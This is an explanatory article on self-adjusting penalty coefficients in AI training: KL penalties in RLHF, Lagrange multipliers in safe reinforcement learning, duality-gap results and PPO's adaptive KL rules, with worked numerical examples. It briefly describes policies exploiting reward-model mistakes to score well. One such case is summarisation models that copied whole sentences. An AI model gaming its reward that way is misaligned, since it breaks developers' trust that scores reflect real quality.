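# Self-adjusting penalty coefficients in AI training and their effect on model behaviour

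## What penalty coefficients are and how they adjust themselves

A penalty coefficient is a number that sets how much a penalty counts against a model's main goal during training. For example, developers who train a chatbot on human feedback want its answers to score higher but also to stay close to those of the model it started from. The coefficient sets how much a given amount of drift lowers the score. Developers can choose a fixed coefficient or use a rule that automatically raises and lowers it during training. Such rules adjust the KL coefficient in some versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the entropy temperature in soft actor-critic (SAC, an algorithm common in robot control), and the Lagrange multipliers used to keep safety costs below a limit.

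### The basic quantities

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. The model being trained is called the policy, and it is represented mathematically as a probability distribution over actions or responses. For example, a chatbot might answer a yes-or-no question "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. The score is called the reward, such as a point for every metre a simulated robot advances, and the rewards from one episode (a single run through the task) add up to its return. For language models, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons which of two answers people prefer.

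The reference model is a frozen model that the policy should stay close to. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), it is typically either a copy of the policy taken after training on human demonstrations or the pretrained base model. Developers may also replace it between rounds. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method that adds a safety constraint to RLHF, the second round uses the first round's finished model as its reference, so drift is then measured from that model.

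KL divergence measures that drift in nats. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, averaged over the responses the policy produces. If the reference model answers "yes" and "no" equally often and the policy now answers "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, explains that without a penalty on this divergence, training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that score well only because the reward model makes mistakes.

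Entropy measures how random the policy is, without comparing it to a reference model. A policy that splits evenly between two answers has an entropy of about 0.69 nats, one that splits 0.9/0.1 has about 0.33, and one that always gives the same answer has zero. Training methods often reward entropy so that the policy keeps trying new actions.

Cost is the quantity a safety constraint limits. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained a simulated car that incurs a cost of 1 for every step it touches a hazard. Each episode has 500 steps, and the cost limit is 25. The limit applies to the average over episodes, so a policy can satisfy it and still exceed 25 in some episodes.

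### A weighted sum or a constraint

There are two ways to put a goal and a penalty into one training problem. A fixed weighted sum maximises

reward − coefficient × penalty

with a coefficient that somebody chose in advance. The standard RLHF objective has this form, with the KL divergence as the penalty and β as its coefficient. A constraint instead asks for the highest reward among policies whose cost stays at or below a target.

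The difference matters because a coefficient has no natural units. A cost limit of 25 allows an average of 25 steps of contact per episode, and anyone can check a finished model against it. A coefficient of 0.3 can't be interpreted without knowing the scales of the reward and the penalty, and even then it sets the trade-off between them without fixing the level of cost that results. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero. Finding a fixed coefficient that met this requirement without overshooting it badly took seven full training runs, while a method that worked on the constraint directly needed one.

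Sometimes no coefficient gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The correct solution is the point where sin(x) equals ε. Suppose we instead minimise the weighted sum cos(x) + c × sin(x). Any c below 1 sends x to π/2, where the condition fails, and any c above 1 sends x to 0, where sin(x) is lower than it needs to be. At c = 1 the two ends tie. No choice of c gives the correct solution because the weighted sum is concave over this range, so its minimum is always at an end.

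Their objection is also about accountability. Raising a cost limit visibly relaxes a requirement, whereas lowering a coefficient also relaxes it but, in their words, "passes for hyperparameter tuning". They confine the argument to non-negotiable requirements, such as a safety limit on collisions, which seems right. A KL penalty often expresses a softer preference, since few developers have a firm view on how many nats of drift are acceptable, and a fixed weight may be adequate for that.

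### The Lagrangian and the multiplier update

The Lagrangian turns a constraint back into something that looks like a weighted sum, except that the weight is free to move. Write R(π) for the average return of policy π, C(π) for its average cost and d for the target. Then

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

where λ, the multiplier, can never go below zero. Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and, at the same time, for the λ that makes L as small as possible. Suppose the cost is above the target. The bracket is then positive, and raising λ pushes L down without limit, so no policy in violation can be the solution. Suppose instead that the cost is below the target. Now the smallest L comes at λ = 0, the penalty vanishes, and plain return is all that remains. The two opposed searches therefore recover the original constrained problem.

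The update rule follows in one step. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(C − d), so moving λ downhill means adding a multiple of the gap between cost and target:

λ becomes max(0, λ + step size × (cost − target))

The multiplier λ rises while the cost exceeds the target and falls while the cost is below it. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the case where the step size is zero, so λ keeps its initial value. In practice, a program alternates between updating the policy (the primal side) and updating λ (the dual side), which is why the method is called primal-dual training. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that in theory the policy should learn quickly and λ should change slowly, so that the policy has adapted to the current λ before it changes again.

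SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning, uses a cost limit of 25, an initial λ of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. With these settings, if the average cost stays at 30, 5 over the limit, each update adds 0.035 × 5 = 0.175 to λ, which reaches about 1.75 after ten updates. If the policy then brings its cost down to 23, λ falls by only 0.07 per update and takes about 25 updates to return to zero. If the cost is exactly 25, λ stays at its current value.

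The penalty coefficient λ accumulates past violations. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) identify this rule with integral control from control engineering, which is prone to overshoot and oscillation. They add terms that react to the current gap between the constrained quantity and its limit, and to how fast that gap is changing.

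The arithmetic above holds only for the plain rule. SafePO instead passes the gap to Adam, a standard optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. The 0.035 is then Adam's learning rate, and the step no longer depends much on the size of the violation. Tetteh and Fleming used a similar library, OmniSafe, and in two of their runs the first measured costs were 45.45 and 150.40 over the limit. The plain rule would have raised λ by about 1.6 and 5.3, but Adam moved it from 0.001 to 0.036 in both runs. With a gap that stays at 5, Adam adds roughly 0.035 per update, a fifth of what the plain rule would add. Readers therefore need to know which optimiser a paper used to interpret a reported step size of 0.035.

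### Why the multiplier acts as a price

Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation", and the comparison is fairly exact. Policy-gradient methods give each action an advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the average action in that situation. With a constraint, each action has one advantage for reward and another for cost, and training combines them as reward advantage − λ × cost advantage. In one of Bista's exercises, an action has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 0.8. When λ = 2, the total is 3 − 1.6 = 1.4, so training makes the action more likely. When λ = 4, the total for the same action is −0.2, so training makes it less likely.

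Once training settles, the multiplier λ also equals the extra return that one more unit of allowed cost would make possible. This follows from the curve of best achievable return against allowed cost. A policy that maximises return − λ × cost stops where the slope of that curve equals λ, because beyond that point another unit of cost adds less than λ to the return. Spoor and colleagues use this slope to judge how restrictive a limit is.

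Tighter limits should then have higher multipliers, and in their simulated navigation tasks they do. When a robot had to drive to a goal, the best fixed multiplier was 2.31 for a limit of 25 and 4.67 for a limit of 10. On a button-pressing task, it rose from 4.33 to 7.95. These multipliers are in rescaled units, because the runs rescale the gradients so that reward and cost weigh equally at λ = 1. This interpretation of λ holds less closely before training settles, when λ may be high simply because the policy spent a long time violating the limit early on.

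### One loop with five parts

Every self-adjusting coefficient is adjusted by the same loop. The training algorithm measures a quantity, compares it with a target, and applies an update rule that turns the gap into a new coefficient within set bounds. The new coefficient affects the policy, which changes the next measurement.

| Coefficient | Target | Measurement | The coefficient rises when |
|---|---|---|---|
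| KL coefficient (β) | a level of drift, such as 6 nats | KL divergence from the reference model | drift is above the target |
| Entropy temperature (α) | a level of randomness | entropy of the policy | entropy is below the target |
| Multiplier (λ) | a limit, such as an average cost of 25 | average cost of recent episodes | cost is above the target |

Researchers choose the target and nearly always state it in their papers, but Spoor and colleagues complain that they often set this cost limit arbitrarily, without asking how restrictive it is for the task. For example, Tetteh and Fleming apply a limit of 25 both to episodes of 500 steps and to episodes of up to 1,000, where it permits half as much contact per step.

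The software usually supplies the cost measurement. *Goal-Oriented Bundle Management and Flow Control for Deep-Space Communications via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its measurement in unusual detail. Its controller averages the cost of all episodes completed since the last multiplier update. It changes λ only after the policy update, so the new value first affects the next batch of data. Tetteh and Fleming update λ before the policy. In OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods*, the text puts the multiplier update after the policy updates, but the outline of the code lists it before them.

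Researchers choose the update rule's form, step size and starting value, and careful ones list these in an appendix. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) uses a multiplicative rule instead of the plain additive one for one of its coefficients. It multiplies the coefficient up or down according to whether a measured safety rate falls short of its target, so the size of each change depends on the coefficient's current value. A coefficient updated this way could never leave zero, so the method keeps it between a fixed minimum and maximum. Some controllers also divide the gap by a scale factor before the update, which, according to the deep-space paper, changes the numerical update but not the constraint.

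These settings matter, even though they appear in an appendix. OmniSafe warns that a large initial λ or learning rate can leave the agent with low reward, and that small ones can let it violate the constraint. *LOCU* (2026), which handles several constraints at once, also reports that results are sensitive to the initial λ and to the relative step sizes of the policy and multiplier updates. Yet published starting values vary considerably. Spoor and colleagues start at 1.0, while Tetteh and Fleming use 0.001 in some runs and 0 in others.

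Zero is the natural floor for a multiplier, but a ceiling is optional. The source code of OmniSafe (2023) sets one only if the user asks for it. Tetteh and Fleming set no ceiling for the standard multiplier, a ceiling of 2.0 for two other algorithms, and 100 for a PID controller. Once a multiplier reaches its ceiling, it stops rising, however long the violation lasts. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose controller adjusts λ from episode to episode after deployment, derives its ceiling from a stated rule. The researchers tested eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and chose the largest one up to which average return stayed above 75% of its unpenalised level. In effect, this rule sets in advance how much performance may be given up for safety. The resulting ceiling was 1 in the simplest environment and between 10 and 30 in the other four.

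How the multiplier λ affects the policy depends on the loss function, which is usually already set in the training software. SafePO and OmniSafe both divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, which keeps updates from growing as λ grows. At λ = 4, reward therefore has a fifth of its original weight and cost has four fifths. Someone who sees only the logged λ might wrongly assume that the weight on reward stays constant as the penalty grows.

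All of these settings are known before the run begins. The coefficient trajectory, the series of values that λ takes during the run, is a result of training, so a table of hyperparameters doesn't include it. Spoor and colleagues plot theirs in a supplement, and *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* plots its own in an appendix. In the second paper, the average multiplier peaks at 0.25 to 0.46 of its ceiling, within the first three episodes in most environments, and then slowly declines.

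## What fixes the final trade-off: the target, the coefficient or the path of training

The final balance between reward and drift or cost in a penalised training run could depend on the target, the coefficient or the path of training. With a KL penalty and ideal training, the target and the coefficient determine each other, and the path makes no difference. With safety constraints, the correspondence between target and coefficient is looser, and in some very simple problems it fails completely.

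### The reward-tilted policy

Take a single prompt. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to response y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. KL-penalised training maximises

Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × Σ π(y) × ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where both sums run over all responses. The probabilities also have to add up to 1, and an extra multiplier ν enforces that. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the slope with respect to each π(y) to zero:

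r(y) − β × (ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + ν = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models, calls the result the "reward-tilted reference".

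*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that the objective's value for any policy π equals β × (ln Z − the KL divergence of π from π*). That divergence is zero only when π is π*, so no other policy does as well. KL-penalised training is therefore an attempt to match one particular distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this distribution as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, an optimal policy would put no probability on a response that scores even slightly below the best.

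For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 3, and the reference model gives them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At β = 1, the weights in the formula are 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, 0.09 × 2.72 ≈ 0.245 and 0.01 × 20.1 ≈ 0.201. Dividing each weight by their sum, about 1.35, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15.

| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 3) | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) |
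|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 2.28 | 2.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 2.99 | 4.57 |

### One coefficient for each level of drift

As β falls, the KL divergence of the best policy always rises. Its rate of change with respect to 1/β is (1/β) × the variance of the reward under that policy, which is positive unless every response scores the same. Each β therefore corresponds to exactly one level of drift. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) starts from a limit on KL divergence instead, and proves that the highest-reward policy within the limit is unique, that it has the same tilted form, and that the limit determines the strength of the tilt. In the example, a developer who sets β =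 1 and one who allows 0.33 nats of drift get the same policy.

The coefficient β is then the multiplier of the KL constraint. Like λ for the cost constraint, it gives the rate at which the expected reward rises as the limit is loosened. At β = 0.5, raising the KL limit slightly increases the expected reward at a rate of 0.5 per nat.

This match is limited in two ways. First, drift in the example cannot exceed −ln(0.01), or about 4.61 nats, which the policy approaches as it settles on C. A target of 6 nats would never restrict the policy, and a controller with that target would push β towards zero. Second, Yang and colleagues apply their limit to each prompt separately, so different prompts would need different coefficients. A single β fixes only the average drift, and some prompts will drift much further than others.

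Equal proportional cuts in β also add very different amounts of drift. Halving β from 2 to 1 adds 0.29 nats, halving it again adds 2.51, and a third halving adds 1.73. Drift grows fastest where the policy is split between low-scoring and high-scoring responses, because the variance of the reward is large there. In this region, cutting β by a fifth, from 0.73 to 0.58, doubles the drift from 1 nat to 2, while the same proportional cut from 2 to 1.6 adds less than 0.04 nats.

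GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a difference in reward multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(difference/β). Because of this exponential, a reward difference of only 0.01 at β = 0.001 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and the best policy gives practically one answer. If two responses have equal rewards, no value of β changes the odds between them. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

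All of this makes a coefficient hard to choose in advance, even where it is formally equivalent to a target. Dymetman considers a case where a checker marks each response as correct or incorrect and the developer wants 90% correct. The required β is 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, 0.45 if it is right half the time, and infinite if it is right 90% of the time, since no change is needed. He recommends specifying the success rate and calculating β from it. A KL target would have the same problem, because by his formulas reaching 90% takes 1.76 nats from the weakest of these base models and 0.37 from the middle one.

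### The zero duality gap

For a safety constraint, the corresponding question is whether some fixed λ gives the same best result as the limit on cost. For any λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d) over all policies. D(λ) is at least the best return within the limit, because any policy within the limit has C(π) ≤ d, so the penalty doesn't reduce its value. The duality gap is the difference between the smallest D(λ) and that best return. If the gap is zero, the best λ gives exactly the value of the constrained problem.

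*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero under three assumptions. The rewards and the signals used in the constraints must be bounded. At least one policy must satisfy every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition). The search must cover all stochastic policies, meaning every way of assigning probabilities to actions in each situation.

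The result is surprising because a zero gap normally requires concavity, and return is not a concave function of the policy. The proof describes each policy by the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Return and cost are weighted sums of these shares, and any blend of two policies' shares belongs to some policy. If one policy has a return of 10 at a cost of 40 and another has a return of 4 at a cost of 10, an equal blend of their shares gives a policy with a return of 7 at a cost of 25. The curve of best return against allowed cost is therefore concave, so it has no dents that maximizing a weighted sum of return and cost would miss.

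A neural network can't represent every stochastic policy, so the gap is no longer exactly zero. Paternain and colleagues show that it is at most (largest reward + multiplier × largest constraint signal) × ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures the network's error in approximating an arbitrary policy and γ is the discount factor for each later step. Suppose both signals are at most 1 per step, the multiplier is 2, ε is 0.001 and γ is 0.99. The gap is then at most 0.3, while returns can reach 100.

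That is reassuring if ε is small. The paper warns that commonly used networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, so they can't approximate every policy. In its test, an agent on a grid had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when an exact solver found the best policy for each λ. It shrank more slowly when a single gradient step replaced the solver, and a coarser representation of the policy made it larger.

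The theorem also doesn't cover constraints on divergence from another policy, although Paternain and colleagues expect that it could be adapted to them. It doesn't cover problems where the designer is unsure how the environment behaves and wants the best worst-case result, either. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example of such a problem in which the gap is positive and closes only when the uncertainty disappears.

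### When the right multiplier doesn't give the right policy

A zero gap means that two problems have the same best value. It doesn't guarantee that training with the best multiplier will find the best policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that moves between a hub and two sites. From the hub it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the hub. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the hub. The best policy is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step.

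If fixed weights replace the constraints, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at the hub and λ₁ or λ₂ for each step at a site. If both weights are below 1, it spends half its time at the hub, which leaves too little for the sites. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, it stays at the site with that weight forever. If both equal 1, the optimal value, every location gives the same reward, so all policies do equally well. The optimal multipliers therefore contain no information about which policy to use.

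Adapting the multipliers solves the constrained problem only on average. In a primal-dual run of 400,000 rollouts, the multipliers rose and fell around 1, and the policy switched between always staying at a site and always leaving it. The agent met the constraints when averaged over time, but neither policy meets them on its own. The policy also changed later than the multipliers did. One multiplier passed 1 at about rollout 382,000, and the policy changed at about rollout 390,000. A developer who stopped this run and kept the latest policy would have one that violates the constraints.

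Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose training a policy that takes the multipliers as an input and continuing to update them while the agent operates. A KL penalty avoids this difficulty in the ideal case, since each β above zero has only one best policy.

In the cos/sin problem of Ramirez and colleagues, which is to minimise cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below ε, the solution isn't even among the ties. With ε = 0.6, the solution is x ≈ 0.644, where cos(x) = 0.8 and the multiplier is ε/√(1 − ε²) = 0.75. If the coefficient is fixed at 0.75, the sum to minimise, cos(x) + 0.75 × sin(x), equals 1.25 at the solution, 1 at x = 0 and 0.75 at x = π/2. The solution is the highest point of the curve, so gradient descent moves away from it, towards x = 0 or x = π/2 depending on where it starts.

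Updating the multiplier with the plain rule doesn't work either, because x oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at an end. Ramirez and colleagues succeeded with a PI controller, which adds a term proportional to the current violation to the accumulated violations. With their settings, if sin(x) exceeds the limit by 0.01, this term immediately raises the multiplier by 0.12 and pushes x back down. If sin(x) falls below the limit, the multiplier drops and x rises again. With enough of this damping, x settles at the solution, even though that point is a peak when the coefficient stays at 0.75. After 1,000 iterations, x had reached the correct solution at every limit they tested, and the multiplier had reached its optimal value.

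Such a run at ε = 0.6 would end with a multiplier of 0.75, but training again with the multiplier fixed at 0.75 would give a different result. The final coefficient alone, even if exact, may therefore not be enough to reproduce a model.

This example doesn't contradict the zero-gap theorem, because it allows only a single value of x. Suppose the solver could choose at random, taking π/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The average of sin(x) would be 0.6, which meets the limit, and the average of cos(x) would be 0.4, better than 0.8. Stochastic policies fill the dent in the trade-off curve in the same way. However, 60% of the draws exceed the limit, which may be acceptable when the limit applies to an average but not when every case has to meet it. Randomising also doesn't help when the requirement concerns the finished network itself, such as its size.

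### The cost of tuning and the visibility of changes

Most practical problems are less extreme, and a good fixed coefficient often exists, but Ramirez and colleagues argue that it still takes a lot of work to find. In one experiment, they trained a linear classifier on 400 points and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as fixed coefficients and then as step sizes for updating a multiplier.

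None of the fixed coefficients produced the target of 70%. The 14 smallest gave between 50% and 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. An adapting multiplier met the target at 15 of the 20 step sizes, with an accuracy of 84%. The nearest fixed coefficient, 2.15, gave an accuracy of 74%.

The successful runs ended with a multiplier of about 1.83, between the grid values of 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might find a fixed coefficient there that meets the target. So the experiment shows that a step size is easier to choose than a coefficient, but not that a fixed coefficient must fail.

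Finding a coefficient also took effort in their sparsity experiment, which needed seven runs. The goal was to train a network to classify handwritten digits with at most 50% of its weights active. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% active and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. Five more runs narrowed the range until 0.221 gave 50.5%, which they accepted as close enough. Training accuracy was 99.97% with a quarter of the weights active and 99.99% with half, which gives little support to their claim that overshooting the limit hurts performance. Using a multiplier added little computation, at 1.6% per run in this experiment and 5.2% in the classification task.

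They argue that lowering a coefficient can pass for tuning, while loosening a limit is visible. That argument doesn't depend on these drawbacks. Suppose a developer requires a language model to give no unsafe responses but trains it with a fixed penalty. The model may then give a few unsafe responses in return for slightly more helpful answers, and that trade-off isn't written anywhere in the training objective.

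The argument holds only if outsiders can see the target. A company that keeps its cost limit private can relax it as quietly as it can lower a coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues accept that the rate of unsafe responses can also be measured after training with a fixed penalty, but reply that there would be no stated level to compare it with.

They leave soft preferences to penalties and discuss several other objections. One is that fixed penalties are simple and often good enough. They answer that reaching an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement, and that multipliers can use most of the same training software.

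The more serious objections concern whether constraints work. Deep-learning programs estimate a constraint from small batches of data, so the multiplier responds to noise, and training can oscillate or diverge. Damping helps but adds settings to tune. A model that satisfies a limit on its training data may also violate it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that fixed penalties suffer from the same noise and the same failure to generalise. That is a fair reply when choosing between the two methods, but it also means that setting a target does not guarantee the finished model will meet it.

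### Limited models and early stopping

The tilted formula assumes that the policy can take any form and that training continues until the policy can improve no further. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the target distribution, which the reward, the reference model and β define, from the question of whether training reaches it.

Dymetman gives a small example of a model that can't reach the ideal policy. The task is to produce three symbols, each chosen from three options, so that the first matches the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first symbol when it picks the third. The ideal policy for a small β would spread its probability over all nine correct sequences in roughly the reference model's proportions.

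At β = 0.2, the trained policy instead put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one sequence. The same kind of model could have come much closer to the ideal distribution, but it would have given more wrong answers, and the objective gave more weight to correctness. The trained policy still depends on β, but the formula for π* no longer describes it.

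When training stops early, its path affects the final trade-off even if the model can represent the best policy. In the three-response example with no KL penalty, if each update multiplies every response's probability by exp(0.1 × reward) and rescales, the policy after ten updates is exactly the best policy for β = 1. After twenty updates, it is the best policy for β = 0.5. The number of updates therefore sets the trade-off, as the coefficient otherwise would, even though the logged β is zero throughout.

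Ordinary gradient ascent follows a different path because it initially reinforces B more than C. Response C has the highest reward, but the policy produces it only 1% of the time at first. If gradient ascent on the three responses' log-probability scores stops when the drift reaches 0.33 nats, the probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.59, 0.385 and 0.025, and the expected reward is 0.46. The best policy with the same drift has an expected reward of 0.63 and produces C six times as often. Two models with the same measured KL divergence can therefore behave quite differently.

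Real runs also drift from the original model by amounts that the coefficient doesn't determine. Lambert shows a run of OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, trained for about a million episodes with β = 0. The reward climbed while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. He also cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the original model even without a penalty, because it trains on responses the model itself produces.

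*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a threshold. In the earlier work it cites, a penalty raised the reward model's score at the same KL divergence but did not improve the quality that the score was meant to measure.

Adaptive multipliers also need time. In the classification experiment, only the five smallest step sizes, including zero, missed the target. With a step size of 0.001, the multiplier had reached only 1.63 after 10,000 iterations, and the average probability was still 59.6%, more than ten percentage points short of the requirement. A step size of 0.00215 reached the target in the same number of iterations.

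## Adaptive KL penalties in language-model training

Two early rules for adapting the KL penalty coefficient, β, set the pattern for later work. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) adapted β to control how far the policy moves in a single update. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) adapted it to control how far the policy ends up from its starting model.

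### A target for each update

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced, collects a batch of experience with the current policy and then takes several gradient steps on it. The batch becomes a poorer guide as the policy moves away from the version that collected it, and without some restraint the steps can ruin the policy. One version of PPO therefore subtracts β times the KL divergence between the policy before the update and the policy after it. After each update, the algorithm compares this divergence with a target:

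- If the divergence is below the target divided by 1.5, β halves.
- If the divergence is above the target multiplied by 1.5, β doubles.
- Otherwise β keeps its value.

With a target of 0.01 nats, an update of 0.02 nats doubles β for the next update, and an update of 0.005 nats halves it. Even a starting β that is a thousand times too small is corrected in about ten updates, so Schulman and colleagues call the starting value unimportant in practice. They chose 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and found that the algorithm was not very sensitive to them.

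"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" reports that it is hard to choose one value of the penalty coefficient β that works across different problems, or even throughout a single run, and adapts β for that reason. The paper's test supports this only weakly. It trained policies on seven simulated robotics tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The adaptive penalty scored between 0.68 and 0.74, depending on the target. Fixed values of β from 0.3 to 10 scored between 0.62 and 0.72. With no restraint the score was −0.39, so having a penalty mattered far more than adapting it.

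A different method, clipping, scored best, at 0.82, and became the usual form of PPO. It uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. At the best setting, the objective stops increasing once this ratio rises above 1.2 for a good action or falls below 0.8 for a bad one. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that clipping produces exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient depends on the sample's probability ratio and advantage, and it jumps at the edge of the clipping range. PPO with clipping therefore has an implicit self-adjusting KL coefficient, which doesn't carry over from one update to the next.

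Neither version limits the total distance from the original policy. Suppose a policy draws a steering angle from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and each update shifts the mean by 0.14 degrees. Each update produces a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats from the previous policy. After ten shifts in the same direction, the divergence from the original policy is about 1 nat, and after a hundred it is about 100 nats, even though every update met the target.

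### A target for the total distance

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages of fiction in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They used PPO to maximise a reward model's score minus a KL penalty, which was meant to limit how far the policy moved overall from the model it started from.

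The penalty guarded against the reward model's mistakes. In the style tasks, it also helped define the task, because the labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

For some experiments they adjusted β with what they call a "log-space proportional controller". After each batch, it computes

error = (KL − target) / target, clipped to the range −0.2 to 0.2

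β becomes β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

The gain, 0.1, sets how strongly β responds to the error. Since the error never exceeds 0.2, β moves by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes about 35 updates, whereas the PPO rule doubles it in one. The style runs used two million episodes in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 updates, so doubling β takes nearly 2% of the run.

Because of the clipping, large errors all produce the same response. With a target of 6 nats, β rises by 2% per update whether the drift is 7.2 nats or 60. Smaller errors change β less, so a drift of 6.3 nats raises it by 0.5%. β stops changing only when the drift equals the target, so the rule accumulates past errors much as the safety multiplier λ does, but in the logarithm of β.

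As a side effect, β falls at the start of a run, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, with zero drift. β falls by 2% per update until the drift reaches 80% of the target. If that takes 100 updates, β drops to 13% of its starting value and then needs at least another 100 updates to climb back. A run of 1,950 updates is long enough for this, but a much shorter run could end before β settles.

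The code that Ziegler and colleagues released calculates the gain as the batch size divided by a horizon parameter, which is counted in episodes, and multiplies the clipped error by the result. A horizon of 10,000 episodes and a batch of 1,024 give a gain of 0.102, close to the published value of 0.1. Halving the batch size halves the gain but doubles the number of updates, so β can still double in roughly 35,000 episodes. Using the published gain with smaller batches instead makes the controller react faster per episode.

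*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses the same rule and clipping but generally a different gain, 0.2. With this gain, β can change by up to 4% per update and double in as few as about 18 updates.

### The same coefficient with different drift

Ziegler and colleagues built the controller to make their experiments comparable. Models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended up with "quite different values" of KL divergence, though they don't report how large the differences were. When two models have different KL divergences, it is hard to tell whether a difference in quality comes from the training method or from how far each model drifted from the original.

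In the ideal case, each β corresponds to exactly one level of drift, so seeds shouldn't matter, but these runs had not reached that point. For a smaller model with an automatic sentiment score as its reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward at each level of drift by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After two million episodes, the length of their main runs, a significant gap remained between the trained policies and this optimum, though longer training largely closed it. A fixed β therefore determines the drift a run would eventually reach, but not its drift when training stops. The controller corrects for this by adjusting β to reach a target drift.

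The KL targets were 6 nats for descriptive text, 10 for positive sentiment and 8 in an experiment with the automatic score. Each continuation was 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so 6 nats is a quarter of a nat per token. At 6 nats, the policy typically gives its own continuations about 400 (e⁶) times the probability that the reference model gives them. At 10 nats, the factor is about 22,000.

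For summarisation they kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They had scaled the reward model so that its scores on the reference model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1, which makes these coefficients easier to interpret than most. A gain of one standard deviation in reward offsets the penalty for 10 nats of KL divergence from the reference model at β = 0.1, and about 33 nats at β = 0.03.

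The penalty could not correct a flaw in the human judgments. The summarisation models trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, possibly because copied sentences are quick to check and usually accurate. A KL penalty guards against a reward model that fails on unfamiliar text, but here the reward model seems to have learned what the labellers preferred.

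### Whether the schedule changes the result

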